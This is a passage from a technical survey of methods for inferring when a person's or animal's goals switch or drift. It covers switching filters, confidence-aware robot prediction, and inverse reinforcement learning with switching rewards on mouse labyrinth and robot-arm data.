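This limits how much worse an observer's predictions can get from allowing for a switch of goal when none occurs. The observer's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actions that happened, so lower is better. Over t steps without a switch, allowing for one adds at most log(t + 1) to the score, which is 6.9 for 1,000 steps using natural logarithms. With a constant switch probability of 5 per cent per step, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps and reaches 51 over the same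 1,000 steps.

However, the schedule takes longer to detect a change of goal late in a long walk, because the probability it assigns to a switch falls from 5 per cent at step 19 to 1 per cent at step 99 and 0.1 per cent at step 999. It also depends only on the time elapsed, so someone who has switched five times in 50 steps gets the same 2 per cent chance of another switch as someone who has never switched.

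Orseau and colleagues asked when it makes sense to describe a moving object as pursuing a goal rather than reacting mechanically to what is in front of it. In one example, a triangle in a grid heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. An agent that can switch goals fit this path best, with a score of 30.3 (lower is better), compared with 64.5 for a mechanical device and 92.1 for an agent with a fixed goal. Without the prior that allows switching, the device would have fit best, and the triangle would have appeared to have no goal. This is a single path steered by the experimenters, but it shows how assuming a fixed goal can make a change of purpose look like a lack of purpose.

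A list of possible goals is not always available, and what a person wants can change gradually or abruptly. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to handle both kinds of change. The method runs inverse reinforcement learning on short windows of recent behaviour and uses each result to update a running belief about the person's reward function. Gradual changes shift this belief slightly with each update, while a sharp difference between two successive beliefs is flagged as a change of intent. In a simulated environment, the method tracked changing rewards and identified changes of intent. A robot teammate could use these results to improve the team's performance.

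The length of the window involves the same trade-off as the switch probability, since a short window reacts quickly but contains little evidence. A window also discards old steps regardless of what the new ones show. An observer in the corridor who judged by the last three steps alone would favour B by two steps to one if the visitor strayed, took one step towards A and strayed again. The switching filter with a 5 per cent switch probability would still give A a probability of 0.65, because it retains some of the evidence from her long walk. Hughes and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping a belief from one window to the next.

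### Following a target among many goals

*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) applies the switching filter to a moving target that may have dozens of possible destinations. The filter also estimates how directly the target moves, using a parameter that plays the role of β in Boltzmann-rational choice. It keeps a separate estimate of this parameter for each possible goal and updates these estimates along with the belief about the goals.

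One experiment measured what each addition contributes by comparing four versions on 500 simulated journeys across a grid with obstacles and 45 possible destinations. Every 30 to 100 steps, the target picked a new destination at random and changed how directly it headed there.

| Version | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy of predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed directness | 0.17 | 0.33 |
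| Fixed goal, estimated directness | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Switching goal, fixed directness | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Switching goal, estimated directness | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing the goal to switch. Estimating directness without switching does not help find the goal, because that version cannot distinguish an erratic target from one that has changed goals. A random guess among 45 goals would score 0.02, compared with the average of 0.34 here. Several destinations often lie in the same direction, which helps explain why the average isn't higher. Having many goals also slows detection. A 5 per cent switch probability split equally among 44 alternatives gives each about 0.1 per cent, and in the two-door corridor a probability that low meant waiting five steps instead of two.

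A switching filter can become unstable if it assumes the wrong directness. In one test, the researchers fixed the directness parameter at 8 when its true value was 2, so the filter expected a much straighter path than the target took. Its inferred goal swung back and forth between consecutive steps, while the version that estimated directness stayed steady. The corridor example shows why the wrong value causes these swings. If the observer assumes that 98 per cent of the visitor's steps go the right way, when only 80 per cent do, a single stray step cuts the belief in A from 0.999 to 0.28, and the next good step restores it to 0.95.

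Yin and colleagues also tested the full method on public recordings of pedestrians in five scenes. Its average error over the next 4.8 seconds was between 0.34 and 0.46 metres, while three trained prediction models averaged between 0.54 and 1.47 metres. Some of those models did better when judged on the best of 20 forecasts, but a robot cannot identify the best forecast in advance. The comparison is not quite even, because the filter could use a pedestrian's whole path so far, while trained models get 3.2 seconds of it in the standard test. The results also do not measure how quickly the filter detects a pedestrian's change of goal.

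In eight hardware trials, the filter followed changes of goal, and each update took under two milliseconds on average. The target was a flying or four-legged robot, and an experimenter moved its goal by hand while it travelled. The experimenter therefore determined when the goal changed, but the robot planned the path.

The filter's forecasts also leave out future changes of goal. They reflect uncertainty about the target's current goal, because the filter divides its simulated paths among the goals according to their current estimated probabilities, but each path keeps its goal to the end.

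### A detector trained on simulated switches

Someone who slows down and turns around is more likely to have a new goal than someone walking steadily, but a constant switch probability is the same for both. *GUIDER 2.0* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to recognize motion that suggests a new goal. The system helps an operator remotely control a wheeled robot with an arm, for instance in nuclear decommissioning. It infers from the robot's motion which area the operator is driving towards or which object the operator means to grasp.

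The detector takes as input the last three seconds of motion, plus a local map when the robot is driving. One network estimates whether the operator has switched goals within the past half-second. A smaller network then estimates the probability of a switch from several of these recent estimates and summaries of the motion. Neither network receives the list of possible goals, so the detector can detect a change of goal but can't identify the new one.

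The older part of the system finds the new goal by scoring the possible targets according to the robot's movements. Evidence of a switch builds up over a fraction of a second and then fades unless new evidence renews it. While this evidence is strong, the system discounts earlier estimates faster and gives recent motion more weight. For the arm, the score of a target that fits the motion can grow three times as fast, and the score of the previously leading target can decay four times as fast if that target no longer fits. The effect resembles a switching filter whose leak increases when the motion suggests a change of goal. A false alarm does limited damage because the leading target's score decays faster only if the motion has stopped supporting that target.

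Training the detector requires many labelled switches, so the researchers simulated 100,000 journeys of the base and 75,000 movements of the arm. About two thirds contained at least one change of target or approach. The simulator set the time of each change and the type of new target, such as a nearby object or a random one. A small language model then chose a target of that type from a list of feasible ones and gave a brief reason, and a motion planner computed the path. A new grip on the same object or a new approach to the same shelf did not count as a switch, so the detector had to learn to ignore some sudden changes of direction.

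| Result on unseen simulated motion | Driving | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in the test | 17,103 | 18,527 |
| Detected within 0.5 seconds | 96.9% | 99.11% |
| False alarms per minute | 1.568 | 0.147 |

False alarms matter more if real switches are rare. If an operator changed destination once every ten minutes, then at these rates the driving detector would raise about 16 false alarms for every real switch, and the arm detector between one and two. The simulated operators switched often, so the high detection rates are a poor guide to how far a user could trust an individual alarm.

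To test the whole system, Contreras and colleagues replayed 100 trials in which 20 people had each performed five tasks with a simulated robot. In driving, the old and new versions both identified the right area by the end of every trial. The new version settled on it 0.54 seconds sooner on average, but it was earlier in 34 trials and later in 28. Its largest gain was 2.38 seconds, in a task with no change of target, while the gain was 0.04 seconds in the task where operators had to redirect the base. The driving results therefore give little evidence that better detection of switches produced the improvement.

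The results for the arm fit the intended explanation better. The largest gain, about 0.7 seconds, came when operators redirected the arm from one cube to another, and the new version was never later than the old one. The new version also ranked the right target first at contact in all 100 trials, compared with 99 for the old one. But there was no gain in a task that combined a new area with a change from a can to a piece of fruit.

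The researchers then ran both versions on 20 recordings of people operating a real robot arm. The new version identified the right target earlier in 13 recordings and at the same time in the other seven. The average gain was 1.73 seconds, but the median was only 0.14 seconds, so a few recordings account for most of the average gain. In these recordings, the operator's intent changed from positioning the robot at the table to reaching for an object. Like the stop at the letterbox, this is the next stage of a plan, so the results are weak evidence about how the system handles someone who reaches for one object and then decides on another.

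### How far simulated switches resemble human ones

The simulated switches in these studies differ from human ones in ways that probably make them easier to detect. Yin and colleagues' targets jump to a random destination at a random moment. The language model in GUIDER 2.0 makes the choice of target more sensible because it can use information about which objects are nearby and which ones the operator has already used. But when a person switches may depend on the same circumstances as which target they choose, while in the simulation the timing and the choice are largely separate.

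People may also move differently from a motion planner after the switch. A planner starts on its new path as soon as it has one, but a person may slow down before deciding, hover between two objects, or begin to turn and then change their mind. The figures for detection within half a second are measured from the moment the simulated target changes. Nobody can see when a person changes goal, and their hand may keep moving towards the old object for a while afterwards.

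People also turn back without changing their goal, as when the player in one of the puzzles used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has to go back for a key. The turn looks much like a change of goal from motion alone. Their method can account for it with a single goal, although the probabilities it assigns to goals may shift sharply when the person starts to backtrack. It can also bring back goals it discarded earlier, by proposing goals close to the person's current position. But a restored goal has to account for the whole path from the beginning, so restoring it corrects the observer's mistake and does not represent a change of goal by the person.

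The human trials of GUIDER 2.0 only partly close the gap. In the redirection tasks, operators started towards one target and switched when instructed, so their movements were real, but the experimenter determined the reason and timing of the switch. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their detection rates apply only to the kinds of redirection in the training data. They also have not yet tested how operators respond when the robot's help changes as they work. If the robot pulls towards the wrong object, the operator will presumably pull back, and the detector might classify that correction as another switch.

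A more realistic experiment would give people a reason to change goals without telling them to. Researchers could block a path or show that a container is empty, then ask participants what they had been trying to do and when they decided to stop. These reports would be imperfect because they rely on memory.

### Widening the forecast instead

A robot that only has to keep out of a person's way may not need to know the person's new goal. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), the robot reduces its confidence in its predictions when a person stops behaving as expected. In the paper's example, a small drone flies through a room where a woman is walking to a known place. She swerves to avoid a coffee spill that the drone's model does not include. A model with fixed confidence keeps predicting that she will walk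 straight on, so the drone may fly too close to her.

Their method uses β in the Boltzmann formula to measure how well the model predicts the person's movements, whatever the cause of any errors. It keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after each movement. While the person heads for the expected place, high values gain weight and the forecast stays narrow. If she swerves, low values gain weight and the forecast spreads out in many directions. The drone chooses a path with at most a 1 per cent predicted chance of collision, so it gives her more room when the forecast is wide. Between updates, the method evens out the belief over β slightly, so that old observations count for less. This is the same leak as in the switching filter, applied to confidence in the model instead of to the person's goal.

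The corridor example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the confidence-aware filter assumes that the visitor wants door A, and the confidence β is either 0.69, as before, or 0, which means random steps. At each step, β has a 5 per cent probability of switching to the other value. The table gives the probability that her next step is towards A after she has walked a long way towards A and then turned back.

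| Steps towards B so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static filter | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Switching filter | 76% | 65% | 46% | 26% |
| Confidence-aware filter | 76% | 72% | 65% | 56% |

After four steps, the switching filter predicts that she will carry on to door B, while the confidence-aware filter's forecast is nearly uninformative. If she does want B, the switching filter's forecast is much more useful, especially to a robot that could open the door for her. The vaguer forecast is safer if she has instead turned back to look for a dropped glove, because door B is then the wrong answer. A list of goals rarely covers everything a person might do, and Fisac and colleagues give an unknown destination as one of the cases their method should handle. But if a forecast is so vague that the person could be almost anywhere, a drone may find no acceptable path.

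Later work has made this approach simpler and faster. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses only two levels of confidence. The higher one leaves the original forecast unchanged, and the designer sets the lower one to match the range of behaviour the robot should guard against. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) keeps a joint belief over goals and confidence, and simulates many possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. This runs about 300 times faster than equivalent methods on an ordinary processor and produces 125 forecasts a second, fast enough for a robot to move among several people with different destinations.

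A joint belief could combine the advantages of both approaches, letting an observer identify a new goal when the evidence supports one and widen the forecast when no listed goal fits. It still needs the leak. Lu and colleagues describe goals and confidence as changing over time, but their update equation is plain Bayes' rule, with no transition step. Suppose an observer in the corridor considers three explanations: the visitor wants A, wants B, or is walking at random. After ten steps towards A, under plain Bayes' rule, it takes six steps towards B for randomness to become more probable than A, and twenty for B to become more probable than randomness. If 5 per cent of the belief in each explanation passes to the other two before every update, B becomes the most probable explanation after three steps.

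## Learning switching reward functions from recorded behaviour

A robot that watches for a change of goal usually starts with a list of possible goals, such as the two doors of a corridor. Scientists who record an animal's behaviour often have no such list. A mouse that roams a maze all night may want water at one time and rest at another, and the scientists have to infer from the recording both what its goals are and when they change.

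A method that assumes the mouse has a single goal can fail completely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* states that its method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere if the recorded behaviour contains conflicting subgoals. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

The scientists have to find both when the mouse changed goals and what its reward functions were, and either would be manageable if they already knew the other. If they knew when the goals changed, they could fit a reward function to each stretch separately, as with the greedy snake. If they knew the reward functions, they could work out which one best explained each step.

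### Guess, fit and repeat

Expectation-maximization (EM) gets round this by starting from a guess and improving it:

1. Choose a rough starting reward function for each goal.
2. For every moment in the record, calculate the probability that each goal was active, assuming that the current reward functions are right.
3. Refit each reward function, weighting every moment by the probability that this goal was active.
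4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

For example, suppose the woman with the thermostat chooses 18, 17, 19, 22, 23 and 21 degrees on six evenings, again with a standard deviation of one degree around the temperature she wants. The observer assumes that she has two equally common goals and starts by guessing 19 and 20 degrees. Under these guesses, the evening at 23 degrees has a 97 per cent probability of belonging to the higher goal, and the evening at 19 has a 38 per cent probability. Averaging the settings, weighted by these probabilities, moves the guesses to 18.3 and 21.4. A second round gives 18.0 and 21.9, and the guesses then settle at about 18 and 22.

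No round of EM makes the record less probable under the model, but EM can get stuck on poor guesses. If both guesses start at 19.5, every evening counts equally towards each goal, so both guesses move to 20 and stay there. Researchers can reduce this risk by running EM from several starting points.

This simple version ignores the order of the evenings, which is often informative. A setting of 20 degrees fits both goals equally well. But if the woman clearly wanted 18 degrees on the evenings before and after, and has a 5 per cent chance of switching goals from one evening to the next, the probability that she wanted 18 on that evening too is 99.7 per cent.

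Later evidence also makes it easier to tell when a goal changed. When the visitor in the corridor takes her first step towards door B after a long walk towards A, the switching filter assigns B a probability of only 22 per cent. If she then continues towards B for a long way, an observer who uses the whole record and the same switch probability assigns B a probability of 80 per cent at that first step.

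### A smooth mixture of goals

Much of this research uses recordings that Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Two groups of ten mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes, which branches in two at every junction. One group was thirsty and could drink at a port at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not thirsty, and its labyrinth had no port.

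Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), assume that a mouse's goals blend into one another. Their method, dynamic IRL, describes each goal by a map that assigns a reward to every place, and lets the weight on each map change over time:

r_t(s) = Σ α_{k,t} · u_k(s)

α_{k,t} = α_{k,t−1} + ε

Here u_k is goal map k, α_{k,t} is its weight at time t, and ε is a small random change whose standard deviation σ sets how fast the weights can move. Two maps and their weights require 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for each of 127 nodes at each of 20 time steps would require 2,540.

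The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed. This resembles EM, but the procedure does not infer which single goal was active, because several can be active at once.

Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to select 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice. From these trips, the method found a water map and a home map. Water was highly rewarding as the mice entered the labyrinth, and home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the other group, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewards many places in the labyrinth but not the entrance. For both groups, it predicted unseen trips much better than methods with a fixed reward function. The fit took 20 minutes on a laptop, but the method needs over a hundred trips.

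It needs so many because all the trips share one set of weights, which depend on the time since the mouse set out. This makes the smooth curves hard to interpret. Suppose 20 mice each switch abruptly from wanting water to wanting home, the first after one second, the next after two, and so on. The share that still want water falls by 5 percentage points a second, although no mouse ever wants a mixture of the two.

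### Goals that follow a Markov chain

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) instead models the mouse as having exactly one goal at a time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) assume that goals follow a Markov chain, so the probability of the next goal depends only on the current one.

HIQL uses a form of EM called the Baum–Welch algorithm. It passes forwards and then backwards through the record to find the probability of each goal at each moment, then uses the results to estimate the switch probabilities. If the mouse probably spent 400 moments seeking water and switched from water to home 12 times, the estimated probability of that switch is 3 per cent per moment. The observer in the corridor had to choose a switch probability, whereas HIQL learns one for each pair of goals.

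The reward functions come from inverting the Boltzmann formula. If a mouse with a given goal turns left at a junction four times as often as right, then with β set to 1, the value of turning left must be log 4, or about 1.39, higher than the value of turning right. These differences give linear equations for the rewards, which a computer can solve directly.

In the labyrinth, HIQL predicted the behaviour of both groups better than dynamic IRL. Zhu and colleagues chose two goals for each group, using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. They called the thirsty group's goals "thirsty" and "tired". Under the first, mice went straight to the water port, and under the second, they returned to the entrance. A mouse that had started back to the entrance was unlikely to turn around for water.

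The researchers also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The rewarded side changed once a mouse had learnt it. HIQL found three "intentions", which the researchers named exploitation, disengaged and exploration. The mice chose correctly 86, 64 and 56 per cent of the time in these, respectively. In the disengaged periods, a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water but chose almost at random after an error. It may have wanted water just as much but paid less attention. The method has no separate category for lapses, so it models any lasting change in behaviour as a switch to another reward function.

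### Where the mouse is and where it has been

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SWIRL, which shares its name with an older robotics method. When a mouse's goals are modelled as a Markov chain, its chance of losing interest in water is the same at the water port as far away from it. SWIRL instead lets the chance of a switch depend on the mouse's location as well as its current goal. It also lets rewards depend on where the mouse has just been, which matters at the port because a mouse that stays there after a drink gets no more water for 90 seconds.

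The researchers tested these additions on a simulated agent moving between water and home in a five-by-five grid. The agent could drink only once per visit and was more likely to change goals after reaching water or home. Only the version of SWIRL with both additions recovered the reward functions accurately. This version still performed reasonably well after the researchers shuffled 30 per cent of the states and actions in the training data.

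Ke and colleagues then divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, without first selecting similar trips. Using SWIRL, they found goals that they named water, home and explore. In explore mode, the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1.0 for leaving the port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving.

The simpler versions produced many rapid switches, including "water" periods in which the mouse never reached the port. In the full version, goals lasted longer, and visits to the port consistently came near the end of a water period. The researchers had not given the model the port's location, so this match is useful evidence that the periods are real. As with hunger, the choice of state matters. If the state doesn't record that the mouse has just drunk, the model can explain the mouse's departure only as a change of goal or as noise.

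In the labyrinth, histories of three or four nodes predicted behaviour better than histories of two, though they hardly changed the inferred periods. But in recordings of mice wandering round an empty arena, adding history made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suggest this happened because they had distorted the timing when preparing the data, by merging repeated movements, such as two bouts of sniffing, into one.

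The original arena experiment also measured dopamine in the mice's brains, which provides a check on the inferred rewards that doesn't rely on behaviour. Inferred reward correlated with dopamine at 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the five goals, and at between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three. This modestly supports treating some of the inferred rewards as something the mice experienced.

### A network that summarizes the past

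Some goals depend on events more than a few steps back. A person may give up on a jammed door after the fifth failed attempt, although the door looks the same as it did after the first. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that uses a recurrent neural network to keep a summary of the behaviour so far, updated at every step. The network uses this summary to assign a weight to each goal.

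PRISM also uses EM. It calculates the probability that goal k was active at step i, which the researchers call the goal's responsibility for that step, as

P(z_i = k | record) = f(φ_i)_k · π_k(a_i | s_i) / Σ f(φ_i)_j · π_j(a_i | s_i)

Here z_i is the active goal, φ_i is the network's input at step i, and f(φ_i)_k is the weight the network gives goal k based on the record so far. The term π_k(a_i | s_i) is the Boltzmann probability of the mouse's action under goal k, and the sum runs over all goals j. Suppose the network gives weights of 0.7 to water and 0.3 to home, and the mouse takes a turn with probability 0.2 if it wants water and 0.9 if it wants home. The responsibility of water is then 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27) = 0.34, so home becomes the more likely goal.

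For a record of n steps and K goals, this takes about nK calculations, while the Baum–Welch algorithm takes about nK² because it covers every pair of successive goals. With three goals and 500 steps, that is 1,500 calculations instead of 4,500. The difference hardly matters in the labyrinth, where this part took 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round of EM and fitting the reward functions took most of the rest.

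PRISM's larger advantage is that it doesn't need a separate state for every possible history. Two successive nodes of the labyrinth give 127², or 16,129, combinations, and four give 260 million. But only a small share of these are possible paths, and Ke and colleagues fitted histories of four nodes in two to three hours, compared with about five minutes for PRISM on the labyrinth.

To gain this speed, PRISM treats the goals at different steps as independent once it has the network's weights, so it cannot use the mouse's arrival at the port to revise what the mouse wanted a few steps earlier. The formula itself also does not favour keeping the same goal, so in the labyrinth Sheng and colleagues added penalties during training to discourage the weights from changing quickly.

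### Two shared tests

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM's memory in a "frustration gridworld", adapted from a test used by Zhu and colleagues. A simulated agent on a five-by-five grid tries to reach the far corner but keeps meeting barriers. A hidden counter records its setbacks, and its chance of changing goal is 15 per cent after one setback, 30 per cent after two, and so on up to 90 per cent. The counter then returns to zero. The agent's location and current goal don't reveal the count, so a Markov chain cannot represent this rule.

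The researchers compared how much value the agent would lose by following the inferred reward functions instead of the true ones.

| Method | Error while pursuing the goal | Error after giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two goals | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two goals | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| One fixed reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |

PRISM also predicted unseen journeys best, but its advantage over HIQL was small for a test designed to make Markov chains fail. The single reward function was the most accurate while the agent still pursued its original goal. In the journey the paper shows in detail, the probability PRISM assigned to the agent having given up rose with the hidden count. The comparison did not include SWIRL.

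PRISM and SWIRL can be compared directly on the labyrinth data. They are scored by held-out log-likelihood per step, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the mouse's actions in recordings it was not fitted to. Scores closer to zero are better. With three goals each, PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL −0.73, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for the action the mouse took. One fixed reward function scored −0.87, a typical probability of 0.42. PRISM's goals were again water, home and explore.

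This lead over SWIRL may overstate PRISM's ability to predict. SWIRL was limited to histories of two nodes, even though longer ones had improved its score. PRISM's network also uses the mouse's current action to weight the goals. Suppose one goal always leads left and another always leads right. Given a left turn as input, the network can put all its weight on the first goal and score perfectly without predicting anything. A fairer test would give the network only earlier actions.

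EM can get stuck. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, the transformer version scored −0.871 in the labyrinth with three goals, the same as with a single goal. This suggests that its three reward functions never became distinct.

### Phases of a robot's task

PRISM's last test, which comes closest to human behaviour, uses BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings in which people remotely operate a robot arm to move objects. Sheng and colleagues used an existing vision model to convert each camera image into a list of numbers, then grouped the images into 2,048 states. They grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions.

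With four goals, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named "approach or depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries were sharp and appeared at similar points with different objects and surroundings. PRISM had no labels for these phases, so it can find recognizable structure in a person's work without them. But the researchers judged the match by looking at the images and did not measure agreement with independent labels.

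Like the stop at the letterbox, these phases are parts of one plan rather than changes of mind. A test of changing goals would need recordings in which, for instance, the operator picks up a cup and then decides to put it back.

### Whether goals change in steps

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes of goal better than a smooth curve does, because HIQL predicted behaviour better than dynamic IRL. Their comparison supports this conclusion only weakly. In their simulated grid, the agent had a 30 per cent chance of switching goals whenever it hit a barrier, so the true changes were steps by design. HIQL also beat dynamic IRL when both had only one goal, so part of its advantage comes from fitting rewards better.

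Dynamic IRL applies the same schedule of weights to every trip, which may explain much of the remaining gap. The simulated agents hit barriers at different times, so no single schedule, smooth or abrupt, could match them all. Zhu and colleagues let the weights change faster, with σ ranging from 0.01 to 10, but this made little difference given enough data, as one would expect if the shared schedule was the main problem. A better test of smooth against abrupt changes would fit both with the same method and give every trip its own smooth weights.

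Other evidence for steps is more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mice alternated between distinct strategies while judging what they saw. Ashwood led both that study and the work on smooth mixtures. In the labyrinth, the periods SWIRL identified ended near the water port or the entrance, which are natural places to switch goals.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, although three of them also developed SWIRL. They argue that natural behaviour continuously blends reusable components and that sharp boundaries are artificial. In one of their recordings, a mouse sniffs while walking, which a single label cannot capture. Their method matched human descriptions of the mice's behaviour better than three alternatives, including a standard one that divides behaviour into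 discrete units.

Most of this evidence concerns body movements at 30 frames a second, and a mouse can walk and sniff at the same time while heading for only one destination. Wang and colleagues divided their labyrinth recordings into separate water, home and explore periods before testing them, so that test can't show whether the goals blend. Most of the components they found there were important for only one of the three goals.

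Behaviour can change sharply even when the underlying wants change gradually. Suppose the value a mouse places on water falls steadily from 1 to 0 over ten seconds, while the value of home rises from 0 to 1. If the mouse chooses between them by the Boltzmann rule with β = 20, the probability that it heads for water falls from 0.98 to 0.02 within two seconds. Modelling the change in values as a sudden switch works well for predicting the mouse's route, but modelling it as gradual is more useful for predicting when the mouse will turn, because it gives some warning.

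The evidence that reward functions change in steps therefore comes mainly from mice and small simulated worlds, over periods of seconds to hours. The only human data in these tests are the robot recordings, which contain phases of short tasks. These tests don't show whether a person's taste in food or politics changes in steps over the years.

### Many reward functions fit the same record

If a reward function can change at any time, behaviour alone cannot rule out that it changed at every step. The visitor who turned back for her umbrella may instead have had a new goal at each step, which happened to match the step she took.

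Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use an earlier result that makes this precise. Let π_t(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in state s at time t, and choose any function ν_t(s) that assigns a number to each state at each time, ending at zero. Then the reward function

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ · E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

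produces exactly the observed behaviour, where E is the average over possible next states s′. There are infinitely many choices of ν, so infinitely many changing reward functions fit. Setting ν to zero gives the least informative one, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In other words, she stepped left because she wanted to step left at that moment. This explains every step but gives no idea what she would do if someone moved the door.

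Researchers therefore have to add an assumption about which changes are plausible. Dynamic IRL assumes a few maps with slowly changing weights, and HIQL assumes a few goals that can return. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward function with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record and extends each period as far as one constant reward function can explain it, then marks a switch and starts a new period. They prove that extending each period as far as possible gives the fewest possible switches, and show that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows.

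The algorithm needs the probability of each action in every state at every time, and a few recordings are not enough to determine these probabilities. Shehab and colleagues tested it on simulated 50-step journeys through a five-by-five grid, in which the reward function changed five times at random times.

| Simulated journeys | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 3.5 |
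| 4 million | 4.8 |
| 8 million | 5.0 |

A short record is consistent with a wider range of behaviour, so a simpler explanation is good enough and the method will miss real changes. All the journeys also shared the same switching times, as if one person's day had been observed eight million times. The result shows what can be identified in principle, but the method isn't yet practical for studying an individual.

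The paper also tests a method that assumes every reward function is a combination of a few unknown features, without limiting how the weights change. This method and dynamic IRL both learned rewards in an open grid and then predicted behaviour after walls were added. The new method's held-out log-likelihood was −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward function, while dynamic IRL scored −1.355. A static method that received the true features scored −1.324, so in this case a poorly recovered changing reward function transferred worse than a fixed one. All the methods learned from exact action probabilities, which real recordings do not provide.

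The methods also differ in whether they assume that a person foresees her own changes of goal. The formula that Shehab and colleagues use assumes she plans with full knowledge of every future reward function, while the other four methods assume she plans as if her present goal will last. People often fall somewhere in between. Someone who packs a lunch at breakfast isn't hungry yet, but a model without foresight would have to infer that she already wants lunch.

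### What the researcher must supply

HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM all require the researcher to choose the number of goals, and predictive accuracy is an unreliable basis for that choice. The table shows PRISM's held-out log-likelihood as Sheng and colleagues allowed more goals.

| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
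| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

Allowing more goals improves the scores, but Sheng and colleagues stopped at four for the robot arm because more goals divided the recordings into fragments they could not name. SWIRL's score in the labyrinth levelled off at four goals, but the fourth mostly split exploration into two similar parts. Some Bayesian methods infer the number of goals from the data. Zhu and colleagues object that these methods are slow to compute, and that the basic versions often produce redundant goals and switch rapidly between them.

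Fixing the number of goals also causes problems after the model has been fitted. If a mouse that has wanted only water, home and novelty begins to look for a mate, the model can represent its behaviour only as pursuit of those three goals. People develop many more unexpected goals over their lives than mice do.

The methods store a separate reward for each state, or for each action in each state. This is practical for the labyrinth's 127 nodes and the simulated grids' 25, but not for a house or a city. Grouping camera images into 2,048 states makes larger problems possible but discards detail, and Sheng and colleagues doubt that any such grouping can preserve the detail that fine manipulation requires. The main versions of the methods also assume that the researcher knows where each action leads. HIQL and SWIRL have versions that do not need this assumption, and Zhu and colleagues used one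 for the mice choosing between spouts.

All these methods learn from complete records, so they can't replace a filter that detects a switch as it happens. Sheng and colleagues tried adding a rule for moving from one goal to the next so that PRISM could follow a person step by step. The preliminary version predicted about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret. It would be simpler to learn a person's usual goals and switch probabilities from recordings, then give both to a real-time filter.

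That would require a long record of one person. In the labyrinth, each method fitted one set of reward functions to the pooled recordings of several mice, which is reasonable for thirsty mice in the same maze but less so for people. The reward function for each goal also stays fixed throughout the record. If someone's idea of a good dinner slowly changes over ten years, a model with a few fixed goals can represent this only as a gradual shift in how often they pursue each goal.

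## Modelling gradual drift and the causes of preference change

A model can track preference drift by giving older evidence less weight, which requires only the dates of the observations. It can also represent what causes the person's preferences to change, which is harder but might let it predict a change before it happens.

### Forgetting old evidence

Exponential forgetting gives an observation of age n the weight γⁿ, where γ is a number just below 1. (Discounting later rewards uses the same formula, but the two values of γ are unrelated.) At γ = 0.95, the latest observation has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and one from 14 steps ago about a half. However long the record, the weights never add up to more than

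1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ) = 20

so the observer's memory is worth about 20 observations.

Suppose the woman with the thermostat wants the room 0.01 degrees warmer each evening, which adds up to nearly four degrees a year. Her settings still vary around the temperature she wants with a standard deviation of one degree. The observer estimates that temperature from a weighted average of her settings.

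| γ | Sum of the weights | Lag behind what she wants now | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.04° | 0.33° |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.19° | 0.16° |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99° | 0.07° |
| 1 (no forgetting, after a year) | 365 | 1.82° | 0.05° |

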